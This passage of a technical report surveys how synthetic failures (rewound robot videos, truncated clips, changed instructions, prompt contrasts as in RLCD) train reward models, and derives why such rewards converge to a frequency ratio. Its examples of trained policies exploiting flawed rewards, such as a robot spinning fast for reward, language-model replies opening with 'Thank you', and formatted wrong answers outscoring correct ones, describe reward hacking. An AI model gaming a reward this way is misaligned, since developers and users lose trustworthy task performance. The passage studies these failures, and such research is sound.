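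When the split comes just as the gripper closes on a cup, the rewound part looks like a lost grip. If the split comes later, with the cup in the air, the rewound part lowers the cup smoothly back to the table. This looks less like a real failure, since a cup that slips falls much faster and may tip over or roll away. The label is right in both cases, because the robot ends up further from holding the cup.

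Every frame keeps the label it had in the original video. In the numerical example, frame 50 appears twice, once as the video plays forward and once as it rewinds, and its target is 0.50 both times. So rewinding changes the history that leads up to a frame but adds no frame that wasn't in the original.

Without rewinding, ReWiND's rank correlation on failed, nearly successful and successful attempts drops from 0.82 to 0.56. The attempts came from policies at different stages of reinforcement learning on 17 simulated tasks that the reward model had not trained on, so the failures were ones that a learning policy really produces. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning with ReWiND raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person also gave the robot a bonus for each success, but in a similar simulated experiment the bonus alone left success near zero, while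 ReWiND reached 79%.

The lack of new frames matters more when a failure leaves the scene in a state that no success passes through. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested ReWiND and two other reward models on robot videos that people had scored. The models agreed with the human ordering for 72% to 77% of pairs on picking up and placing objects, but for 52% to 62% on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50%. In a separate example, ReWiND's reward keeps rising as a robot pours nuts onto a plate and spills some on the table, a state that never appears in a rewound video of a clean pour.

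Tian and colleagues argue that perturbed successes can't faithfully represent the failures that dominate real use, where a robot keeps reacting to the results of its own mistakes. But their test doesn't isolate the effect of rewinding, because another of the models, GVL, only prompts GPT-5 to rate the frames and also did poorly on tool use. Adding written descriptions of typical failures to GVL's prompt barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for those videos improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use.

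Some rewound videos also show things that can't happen. When a pour is played backward, nuts fly up from the plate into the cup. *ReWiND* acknowledges such sequences but argues that they should do no harm, because they won't occur in use. That is probably right about the scores of those sequences. But the model could learn from them to lower its estimate when objects move against gravity, which is an artifact of the editing and doesn't happen in a real spill.

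### Does progress rise with time?

Time labels assume that a successful robot gets steadily closer to its goal, and so do the rewound labels derived from them. Real demonstrations often violate this assumption.

Pauses are the simplest case. People often keep recording after the robot has finished, so the progress label keeps rising while nothing happens. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) collected about a million trajectories from many sources and had to set each source's end point by hand, after looking at ten of its trajectories. The end points of a few sources varied so much that *ROBOMETER* didn't use progress labels for them.

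Detours cause larger errors in time labels. *Grana* (2026) describes a robot that loses a screw during an assembly step. The robot picks up a drill, carries it to the empty hole, puts it back and only then reaches for the screw. It makes no progress for 570 of the step's 1,116 frames, while a time label would rise from 0.22 to 0.73. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) adds hesitation, overshooting and unnecessary adjustments, which can leave the robot farther from success late in a video than earlier.

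Rewinding a demonstration that contains a setback mislabels the setback a second time. In an episode from *UR-VC* (2026), a robot's grip on a cloth slips and wrinkles come back while the time label keeps rising. Played in reverse, the wrinkles would disappear while the label fell. *UR-VC* corrects time labels locally. The corrected labels showed progress about to fall at 13.4% of frames, yet they still had a correlation of 0.98 with time. A reward model can therefore do very well on correlation with time, a common test in this field, and still miss most setbacks.

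Rewinding a video can produce correct labels even when the task is reversible. A reversed video of a robot opening a drawer looks much like a video of it closing one, but the instruction is still to open it, so falling progress is the right label. Falling progress is the wrong label for tasks that look the same in both directions. Stirring a pot backward is still stirring, so the reversed part should count as further progress.

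Newer methods use other evidence alongside time or instead of it. *Event2Reward* (2026) keeps time labels to set the overall scale and uses events from real successes and failures to decide where progress rises or falls. *ProgressFlip* (2026) learns from moments when a person steps in to correct the robot, because models trained on reversed videos tend to overestimate progress in unfamiliar situations. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, count completed steps instead. They divide a task into phases, each with its own list of steps. For each phase, they calculate the share of steps that the robot has completed and not undone, and progress is the average of these shares. In a task with two phases, a robot that has finished the first and half of the second is at 0.75. Waiting and retrying add nothing, and dropping an object can take a step away. A multimodal model decides which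 steps are complete, so these labels are AI judgments rather than construction labels. The model's annotations agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time.

### Stopping early and changing the instruction

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) scores whole robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect) and creates low-scoring examples from successful videos in two ways. It either ends the video early under the same instruction or pairs the full video with a different one. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows partial progress toward putting the pepper on a shelf and no progress toward cleaning the pot.

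Either edit can produce a wrong label. A video cut just before the end may already show a finished task, and a new instruction may happen to fit the video. So GPT-5 mini describes each video and plans instructions for scores 1 to 4, a smaller model writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejects examples whose score doesn't fit. The labels therefore come partly from the edits and partly from AI feedback.

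Changing the instruction comes close to satisfying the isolation assumption, because the video stays the same. The wording could still reveal the label, though the planning prompt asks for instructions in the style of the original. Coverage is weaker because the robot in these videos always moves competently, so the model learns about doing the wrong task but not about clumsy attempts at the right one.

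Lee and colleagues measured what these edits contribute by removing them from the training data of their smaller model. The table gives the average error on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | Natural attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without early stopping | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without early stopping or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

They conclude that the manufactured failures give the model broad coverage, but the last column suggests a narrower conclusion. It covers attempts by real robot policies, including their own failures, and the manufactured examples made almost no difference on these. The rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations and failures made with the same two edits, so it is unsurprising that training on such edits helps there. However, all three versions also trained on more than 7,000 natural attempts from the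 same kind of robot. The manufactured failures might matter more to a developer who has no natural ones.

The larger RoboReward model worked as a reward for real robots. Reinforcement learning using its rewards raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5% to 50% and at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. The same method reached 75% and 90% when a person gave the rewards.

### Adding comparisons between attempts

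It is hard to say whether a failed attempt in which progress rose and fell deserves a 0.4 or a 0.6, but easy to say that it was worse than a success. Liang and colleagues therefore train their reward model, Robometer, on both kinds of label. From a single video it predicts progress and whether the robot has finished. From two videos and one instruction it predicts which video does the task better. The pairs can be

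- a success and a failed or less complete attempt at the same task,
- videos of two different tasks, where only one fits the instruction, or
- a forward clip and a version of it that is partly or wholly rewound.

Both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't use length to pick out the rewound one.

Liang and colleagues tested how much each type of training data helped on attempts from robots and scenes outside the training data, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Robometer scored 0.31 with progress labels only, 0.54 when comparisons were added, and 0.64 when failed attempts were added too. Its correlation with time on successful videos stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so that measure didn't reflect the improvement. In a smaller simulated experiment, failed attempts helped more than comparisons did. Those failures were made by replaying demonstrations with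 random noise in the actions, a method that resembles D-REX.

The choice of network mattered even more. When Liang and colleagues replaced Robometer's pretrained vision-language model with a larger version of ReWiND's network and trained it with the same losses, the score fell to 0.01. Rewound pairs evidently can't make up for a network that doesn't generalize to new robots and scenes.

Robometer also did better than RoboReward in reinforcement learning on a robot arm. It raised success on a one-stage task from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward reached 55%. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, even though training on changed instructions should have taught it not to.

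### Simulating the failure itself

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, argue that clipped and relabeled videos never show a collision or a dropped object. They instead deliberately disrupt a simulated robot and record what happens. Their simulator divides a task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, and disturbs the robot in one of five ways.

| Outcome | What the simulator changes | Label over time |
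|---|---|---|
| Collision | Turns off collision avoidance when planning the path | Rises until the impact, then falls |
| Failed grasp | Shifts the target, so the gripper closes on air | Rises until the attempt, then falls |
| Fall | Adds random rotations while the robot carries the object | Rises until the drop, then falls |
| Jitter | Adds small random noise to the joints at every step | Follows progress on a reduced scale |
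| Recovery | Causes a collision, then plans a clear path | Falls at the collision, then climbs again |

The physics comes from a simulator instead of a reversed recording, so a dropped cup falls. The recovery episodes also contain a setback within a success, which time labels can't represent. The jitter label is more debatable, because a shaky robot may still finish the task. Whether its behavior is worse depends on how much the user cares about smooth movement.

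On a test set from the same 27,000-episode dataset, DenseReward's progress estimates were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.230 for the larger RoboReward model and 0.366 for Robometer. This comparison favors DenseReward because the test labels follow the same conventions as its training labels.

RoboFailAtlas, a test designed independently of Fang and colleagues, contains 124,354 simulated attempts by a robot policy called π0.5, of which 85,969 failed. It sorts the errors into 36 types, such as missing prerequisites and poor coordination. One of its measures is how well a reward model separates successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DenseReward scored 0.64, Robometer 0.75 and the two RoboReward models 0.54 and 0.52. So realistic physics did not make DenseReward reliable on failures it hadn't trained on. Zhao and colleagues' model, trained on other attempts at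 the same tasks, scored 0.99. Reinforcement learning with that model's rewards averaged 50.6% success on five tasks, about ten percentage points more than with the simulator's success signal.

### Four sources of failures compared

These results come from models that differ in size, training data and method, so it is hard to tell how much the failures themselves matter. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) kept the model and training procedure fixed and compared failures from four sources. They used one robot arm and five tasks: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups.

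- Kinesthetic teaching. An operator guides the arm by hand through a deliberate failure, resets the scene and replays the motion for the camera. This is the most expensive source.
- Policy rollouts. A robot policy called π0 attempts the task, and nobody controls how it fails.
- Human video. A person fails at the task on purpose, using their own hands.
- Simulation. A successful demonstration runs again in a simulated copy of the scene with one stage altered, for example with no grip or an early release. Each extra failure costs almost nothing.

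Simulation is the closest of the four to a construction label, because it degrades a known success, but its score also depends on how many milestones the robot reached in the simulator. The method keeps a failure only if the scores from two different simulators agree.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues adapted a separate copy of Robometer to each source. They tested the copies on 250 attempts by two other robot policies, 50 per task. People had scored these attempts for partial success. For three of the tasks, they also used the rewards to improve π0 by reinforcement learning and ran 20 blind trials for each combination of reward and task.

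Average success was 40% with the unadapted Robometer (the "base reward") and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted versions, with kinesthetic teaching the highest. But each average covers 60 trials, so the best and worst sources were only eight successes apart, which is weak evidence for paying an operator to produce failures by hand. Even the worst source had 12 more successes than the base reward.

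In cup stacking, π0's success rate fell from 45% to 5% after reinforcement learning with the base Robometer reward. The scene already contained some stacked cups, and the base Robometer predicted about 0.5 progress before the robot had moved any cup. The training reward also included a success label from a person, but that did not prevent the decline. In a failed pour that people had scored 0.4, the base Robometer's prediction reached 0.77 because of the cup's motion alone.

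More failures did not always help. Ten policy rollouts per task were about as useful as five kinesthetic trajectories, but 20 rollouts made Robometer worse than no adaptation. Simulated failures helped at up to ten per task but hurt at 25 to 30. Human video made about the same difference at every amount. Training also ran longer on larger datasets, so overtraining may have caused the decline rather than the failures themselves. Realistic graphics made no difference with five simulated trajectories per task, but with ten, only the realistic version improved.

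Scores on the 250 attempts poorly predicted success on the robot. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation with robot success was 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for detecting successes, and neither was statistically significant. The scores did show that the base reward was clearly broken on cup stacking. Lee and colleagues had found a much stronger correlation (0.83) in simulation, but their comparison included models at early stages of training, which made the differences larger and easier to detect.

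The unrealistic sources did well, which bears on the coverage assumption. With five trajectories per task from each source, Robometer ranked attempts better after training on videos of human hands than after training on π0's own failures. Manufactured failures apparently don't have to look like the robot's own, as long as they show relevant mistakes in the right scene. However, the adapted models also trained on successes from these five tasks, and the base model did not, so some of their lead over the base reward may come from having seen the scenes.

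The study also doesn't compare rewinding alone with real failures. The base Robometer had already trained on rewound videos, and every adapted version trained on more of them alongside its failures. The rewound videos may have helped, because each failed attempt was scored only at its last frame, so the model had to learn from other videos, including rewound ones, how progress falls along the way. The cup-stacking result shows that rewinding and the rest of Robometer's original training were not enough for that task. To measure what real failures add, researchers would have to adapt one model to successes and rewound copies of them, and another to the same data plus real failures.

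## What a reward model learns from good and degraded samples

Adding noise, rewinding a video and changing an instruction all produce two groups of behavior, one good and one degraded. If the items in each group come from a fixed source, we can calculate exactly what score a reward model converges to as the data grows. The calculation doesn't use an item's value, so the score reflects value only if the two sources differ in a way that tracks it.

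### The score is a ratio of frequencies

Suppose that, for each prompt $x$, the chosen item comes from a source with distribution $p(\cdot \mid x)$ and the rejected item comes independently from a source with distribution $q(\cdot \mid x)$. For example, $p$ could be a large language model and $q$ a small one. Shuffle the two items and call them $y$ and $y'$. Either $y$ came from the good source and $y'$ from the degraded one, or the other way round. Both orders are equally likely before anyone looks at the items, so by Bayes' rule the probability that $y$ is the chosen item is

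$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)\,q(y' \mid x) + p(y' \mid x)\,q(y \mid x)}.$$

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite label and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{P(y \succ y' \mid x)}{P(y' \succ y \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y' \mid x)}{q(y' \mid x)}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the left side equals $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. The best score is therefore

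$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ can be any constant for the prompt.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), a paper on adapting language models to one-sentence feedback, gives this derivation and checks it on a toy problem with 100 possible actions. The reward learned from 100 million pairs matched the formula. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to predict how much sycophancy a model picks up from the two models that wrote its training pairs.

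The Bradley–Terry model fits human preferences only roughly, but it exactly fits labels made by pairing samples from two independent sources, so a good fit isn't evidence that the reward model's scores are right.

The score measures how typical an item is of the good source relative to the degraded one. Suppose 10% of the good source's answers are excellent, 80% are decent and 10% are poor. A degradation turns three quarters of the decent answers into poor ones and changes nothing else, so the degraded source produces 10% excellent, 20% decent and 70% poor answers. The scores are $\log 1 = 0$ for excellent answers, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for decent ones and $\log \tfrac{1}{7} \approx -1.95$ for poor ones. The reward model ranks decent answers above excellent ones, although the good source is clearly better on average.

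The ratio can also give extreme actions the highest scores. If the good policy's actions follow a bell curve centered on action 70 and the degraded policy's actions follow one of equal width centered on 40, the score rises in a straight line past 70 to 100. This happens because, between 70 and 100, an action's probability falls by a larger factor under the degraded policy than under the good one.

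*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) uses this ratio to estimate the distribution of real data. It trains a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise. With equal amounts of each, the classifier's log-odds converge to $\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the distribution of the data and $q$ that of the noise. Because the researchers chose the noise, they know $q$ and can add $\log q$ to recover $\log p$. Ordinary reward modeling doesn't add $\log q$ back. Even if it did, the score wouldn't measure value, because $\log p$ only measures how common an answer is in the good source, which supervised fine-tuning already estimates.

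### When a formatting mark outweighs correctness

Suppose people care only whether an answer is correct. The good source is correct 80% of the time and the degraded source 60%. The good source also puts a formatting mark, such as a heading, in 90% of its answers, and the degraded source in 10%. Within each source, whether an answer has the mark is independent of whether it is correct.

Because of this independence, the score is a sum of one term for each feature. The weight of a feature is the amount by which its presence raises the score:

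$$w_{\text{correct}} = \log\frac{0.8}{0.6} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.98, \qquad w_{\text{mark}} = \log\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 4.39.$$

The table sets the score of a wrong answer without the mark to zero.

| Answer | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the mark | 72% | 6% | 5.38 |
| Wrong, with the mark | 18% | 4% | 4.39 |
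| Correct, without the mark | 8% | 54% | 0.98 |
| Wrong, without the mark | 2% | 36% | 0 |

The reward model scores a wrong answer with the mark 3.41 points higher than a correct answer without it, which gives the wrong answer a 97% chance of being preferred. This prediction matches the labels: in 1,000 pairs, about 97 have a wrong, marked answer chosen over a correct, unmarked one, and about 3 have the reverse.

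The highest-scoring answer is still correct and has a heading, so a policy that can easily produce both may do no harm. Problems arise when correctness is hard to achieve, because adding a heading takes almost no skill and raises the score about four and a half times as much as fixing the answer.

### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure an artifact by asking how often it would identify the chosen item on its own. Let $f$ be a feature that is either present or absent, with frequency $p_f$ in chosen items and $q_f$ in rejected ones. A classifier that uses only $f$ picks the item that has it and guesses if both or neither do. For independent draws, its accuracy is

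$$p_f(1-q_f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_f q_f + (1-p_f)(1-q_f)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_f - q_f).$$

If the feature is more common in rejected items, the classifier can pick the item without it, so the general formula is

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_f - q_f|.$$

In the example, correctness alone gives an accuracy of 0.6, the mark alone gives 0.9, and both together give about 0.92. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore hardly notice if the model ignored correctness. Curci and colleagues want every feature that people are indifferent to, such as formatting or length, to have an accuracy of exactly one half.

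An average over the whole dataset can hide an artifact. Suppose the good source uses headings in 70% of math answers and 30% of coding answers, the degraded source does the reverse, and half the prompts are math. Both sources then use headings half the time overall, so headings predict which answer is good with an accuracy of only 0.5. Within math or coding alone the accuracy is 0.7, and a reward model can exploit this because it also receives the prompt. Curci and colleagues therefore apply the formula to each type of prompt separately.

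Rare features are also easy to miss. A phrase that appears in 1% of chosen answers and 0.01% of rejected ones predicts the chosen answer with an accuracy of only 0.505, but its weight is about 4.6, slightly more than the mark's. The phrase affects few training pairs, but a policy that learns to use it in every answer can gain 4.6 points of reward on each.

### What changes when the rejected item is an edit

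The derivation assumes independent draws, but an edited copy depends on its original. This is true even of the data in *RLVF*, where a model writes each chosen answer by revising the rejected one. Let $k(y' \mid y)$ be the probability that an edit turns the good item $y$ into $y'$. The log-odds that $y$ is the original are then

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)\,k(y' \mid y)}{p(y' \mid x)\,k(y \mid y')}.$$

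There may be no score that reproduces these odds for every pair. For instance, if edits turn A into B, B into C and C into A, then A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the best score depends on which pairs the developer sampled. The mix of edits can therefore change the learned reward even if each edit has a sensible label.

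A simple additive score $r = \sum_j w_j f_j(y)$ makes the effect on individual features clearer. The difference between the two items is

$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \sum_j w_j\,\big[f_j(y_c) - f_j(y_r)\big].$$

Any feature that the edit leaves unchanged cancels out when the rewards of the two samples are compared. If an edit changes only the final number in a math solution, the pair gives no information about the value of a clear explanation or a polite tone. The cancellation is only partial in a neural network, because unchanged text can affect how much an edit changes the reward. The reward model has to allow for this effect, since whether a number is wrong depends on the question.

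When edits change a feature, its weight depends on how many edits remove it and how many add it. If $n_-$ edits remove the feature, $n_+$ edits add it, and nothing else changes in those pairs, the best weight is $\log(n_-/n_+)$. With 300 removals and 100 additions the weight is 1.10, and with equal numbers it is zero, so the edits give no signal about the feature. If every edit removes the feature, the weight has no finite best value and keeps growing until something else stops it.

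The actual pairs must contain as many removals as additions, and a rule that looks neutral may not achieve this. For example, a program might remove the formatting mark where it is present and add it where it is absent. Since 90% of the good answers have the mark, the program makes nine removals for every addition, which gives the mark a weight of $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. More generally, if an edit from $y$ to $y'$ is as likely as the reverse edit, $k$ cancels from the log-odds and the best score is $\log p(y \mid x)$. The reward model then learns how common an item is in the good source. This is less useful when common habits differ from good ones, but it suits estimating a distribution, which *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models* (Ceylan and Gutmann, 2018) does with noise generated from the observed data.

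Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, had already used damaged text to teach a model grammar. Their model had to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, using a dictionary of possible labels but no labeled sentences. They assumed that an observed sentence is better than slightly altered versions of it, and trained the model to shift probability from the altered versions to the original. With 96,000 words of text, training against sentences with two neighboring words swapped led to 74.7% accuracy on ambiguous words, compared with 59.9% when the altered sentences had a word deleted and 35.1% for guessing. Smith and Eisner explain that deleting a word often does little damage, so in this report's terms the ordering assumption is weak for deletions.

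Swaps also show how cancellation can help. Both versions contain the same words, so the model has to use word order to tell which is better. Smith and Eisner compared this with a method that contrasts each sentence with all possible sentences of the same length, where the model can lower its loss by learning which words are common. When they removed rare words from the dictionary, accuracy on all words fell from 90.4% to 71.7% with swaps and from 87.8% to 62.8% with the same-length method. The model trained with the same-length method had learned more accurately which words go with each part of speech, but this didn't help it label sentences.

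### The four assumptions as conditions

We can now state the source, ordering, isolation and coverage assumptions in terms of $p$, $q$ and an intended utility $U(x,y)$. We split each answer into the features $c$ that determine its utility and the remaining features $s$. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates causal attributes, such as factuality, from spurious ones, such as formatting.

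**Source.** The good source should rarely produce anything below some acceptable standard $u$:

$$P_{y \sim p}\big(U(x,y) \ge u\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for a small $\delta$. As a counterexample, suppose a country has moved its capital and the good source always names the old one. The degraded source guesses, and is sometimes right. The correct answer then has $p = 0$ and $q > 0$, so its ideal score is minus infinity. This condition is stricter than a useful ranking requires, because only the ratio of $p$ to $q$ affects the score. The dangerous case is one where the good source is consistently wrong about something that the degraded source sometimes gets right.

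**Ordering.** The chosen item should be better in nearly every pair:

$$P\big(U(x,y_c) > U(x,y_r)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Deleting a random line from a computer program usually makes it worse, but it often improves a program full of leftover debugging messages. These messages are more common in the originals than in the edited copies, so the reward model can learn to favor them. The formatting example fails this condition too. The chosen answer is correct and the rejected one wrong in 32% of pairs, the reverse is true in 12%, and the two are equally correct in 56%.

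When the ordering is perfect ($\varepsilon = 0$) and draws are independent, every item from the good source is better than every item from the degraded one. The labels then separate good items from bad ones but carry no information about which of two good items is better. Training depends more on that comparison as the policy improves.

**Isolation.** Among answers with the same value-relevant features, the other features should be equally common in both sources:

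$$p(s \mid c, x) = q(s \mid c, x).$$

The reason for this condition is that the score splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{q(c \mid x)} + \log\frac{p(s \mid c, x)}{q(s \mid c, x)}.$$

Isolation makes the last term zero. The formatting mark breaks isolation because its frequency depends on the source even among correct answers. Targeted edits can also break it. Srivastava and colleagues note that editing one causal attribute may also change spurious ones, as when changing the clarity changes the length.

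A feature can predict the label without breaking isolation. Suppose 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones include working, regardless of source. With the same correctness rates as before, working appears in 82% of chosen answers and 74% of rejected ones, so its one-feature accuracy is 0.54. A reward model that can detect whether an answer is correct will learn to reward correctness and give the working no extra weight, but a weaker model trained on the same pairs will use the working as a substitute, with a weight of about 0.47.

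**Coverage.** Both sources should sometimes produce whatever the trained policy $\pi$ will produce:

$$\pi(y \mid x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p(y \mid x) > 0 \text{ and } q(y \mid x) > 0.$$

If neither source produces an item, the ratio is undefined and the score comes from the network's extrapolation. Similarly, Gutmann and Hyvärinen's method can't recover the data's distribution in regions without noise samples. For example, if the data consists of positive numbers and the noise of negative ones, a classifier only needs to learn the sign to tell them apart. They also warn that a classifier may learn little about the data's structure if the noise is too different from the data, which is an argument for using near misses as the degraded samples.

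### Correct labels and bad policies

Failures of isolation and coverage can ruin a policy even when every label is correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made trajectories for simulated robots by adding noise to an expert policy, much as in D-REX. They took the labels from the true reward instead of the amount of noise, so mislabeled pairs can't explain a bad policy.

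Causal confusion means relying on a feature that is correlated with the right answer but doesn't cause it. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 pairs, tested them on new trajectories made the same way, and then used reinforcement learning to train policies on the learned rewards.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
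|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain these results. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave 45.0 to the policy trained on it and 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward.

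The feeding robot's reward model learned the wrong goal because of a gap in its training data. Nearly all the training trajectories approach the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon farther back brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to favor moving back instead of getting closer. There was almost no data from behind the person's head, the only place where moving back doesn't bring the spoon closer, and the trained robot moved the spoon toward and even behind the head.

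In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight had little effect at ordinary speeds, but reinforcement learning trained the robot to move so fast that speed dominated the score. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on this task. It didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also depends on.

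Missing information caused a similar failure. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model could observe everything relevant. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the information was essential for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

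*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls causal confusion in reward learning "reward confusion". It isn't inevitable, since Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward in HalfCheetah was roughly aligned with the true one once the dataset was large enough. They attribute this to the task's simple reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

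### Why more of the same data doesn't help

More pairs reduce random error, but they don't change the score that the reward model converges to. In the formatting example, the standard error of the mark's weight falls from about 0.32 with 1,000 pairs to 0.03 with 100,000, but the estimate converges to 4.39, while the weight people want is zero. Curci and colleagues note that, for pairs from two fixed models, the difference in how often each model uses a feature does not average out as the dataset grows.

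Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that in noise-contrastive estimation, the choice of noise matters less as the number of noise samples grows, because the noise distribution is known and the objective corrects for it. Reward model training has no such correction, so the model's target depends on the kind of degradation used.

The experiments of Tien and colleagues differ slightly, because their labels were correct and the main problem was extrapolation. More data can help with that if it happens to cover the missing cases. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% at feeding, but only from 4% to 10% at reaching and from 0% to 1% at scratching. In the reaching task, the reward model's accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% while the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

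Changing the kind of comparison can help much more than adding data. Smith and Eisner got 72.7% accuracy from swaps with 12,000 words of text, but 59.9% from deletions with eight times as much. In the formatting example, the mark's weight would drop to zero if its frequencies were reversed in half of the pairs, so that it appeared in 10% of the chosen answers and 90% of the rejected answers in that half. The weight of correctness would stay at 0.98, and the dataset would be no larger.

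## Getting a worse answer by changing the prompt or input

A language model can usually write a bad answer when prompted to, so one model can supply both the good and the bad answer in a preference pair. Yang and colleagues did this in 2023 with RLCD (Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation), which changes a few words of the prompt. Later methods change the instruction, the image or the model's internal activations. In all of these methods, the quality of the pairs depends on how closely the change's effect on the answer matches what the developer cares about.

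### A label taken from the prompt

RLCD makes two copies of a conversation in which the assistant has to reply next. Just before the reply, it inserts a short description, such as "harmless response" in the first copy and "harmful response" in the second. LLaMA, a base model not trained to follow instructions, then replies to both, and RLCD labels the reply to the first copy as better. A reward model learns from these pairs, and PPO uses it to train LLaMA-7B.

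Of the two design rules mentioned earlier, a large difference in the desired attribute is meant to satisfy the ordering assumption, and similar wording is meant to satisfy the isolation assumption. Yang and colleagues recommend prioritizing similar wording because RLCD was sensitive to very small hints.

Even when two prompts differ by only one word, their replies can differ in tone, length and topic. When the descriptions in the prompts mentioned politeness, the model trained with RLCD quickly learned to start most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. Yang and colleagues removed many of those mentions. In a separate experiment, they used prompts that concerned only harmlessness, and the trained model often gave irrelevant replies. About 80% of the time, GPT-4 still judged these replies less harmful than those of a model trained with AI feedback. An irrelevant reply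 is harmless, so the labels may have been right about harm, but they didn't account for relevance, which users also want.

In the main experiments, people compared 200 pairs of replies for each task on an eight-point scale. The table gives RLCD's average score, where 4.5 is a tie. "AI feedback" means that LLaMA wrote two replies to the same prompt and judged them. "Chosen replies only" means supervised fine-tuning on only the replies to RLCD's positive prompts. The sizes refer to the model that produced the data, and the model being trained was always LLaMA-7B.

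| RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, 7B | 5.62 | 5.88 | 5.97 |
| Chosen replies only, 7B | 4.51 | 5.73 | 5.67 |
| AI feedback, 30B | 4.71 | 4.51 | 4.76 |
| Chosen replies only, 30B | 4.80 | 5.72 | 5.78 |

RLCD's large lead over AI feedback at 7B nearly disappears at 30B. On harmlessness, people saw no difference between RLCD and simple imitation of its chosen replies, although GPT-4 preferred RLCD 70% of the time.

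RLCD's advantage on helpfulness is much larger, but length may explain some of it. With 7B data, its replies to the helpfulness prompts averaged 118 tokens, against 35 for AI feedback and 34 for imitation. Yang and colleagues reasonably note that longer replies may be more helpful, but they didn't compare replies of equal length. In their main example, a user asks what Thomas Edison invented. RLCD's long reply is much more informative than "The light bulb", but it wrongly credits Edison with inventing the video camera.

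The contrast between the prompts seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues used RLCD's positive prompt for both replies in the AI-feedback method, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 71% to 90% of comparisons.

### Checking the reward model against people

Yang and colleagues also tested the reward models on 2,000 examples in which people had chosen the better reply. They estimated how many training labels were correct by comparing the labels with the scores of a separate reward model trained on human preferences.

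| Source of the labels | Harmlessness: correct labels | Harmlessness: reward model | Helpfulness: correct labels | Helpfulness: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback, 7B | 44% | 35.6% | 56% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 7B | 54% | 52.4% | 68% | 64.4% |
| AI feedback, 30B | 46% | 45.7% | 66% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B | 60% | 55.9% | 74% | 66.7% |

With 7B data, RLCD's reward model agreed with people on 52.4% of harmlessness pairs, barely above chance. The label estimates suggest this is because only about 54% of the labels were right, far too few to satisfy the ordering assumption. The true share may be higher, because the reward model used to check the labels also makes mistakes, and the people who supplied its training data had different instructions.

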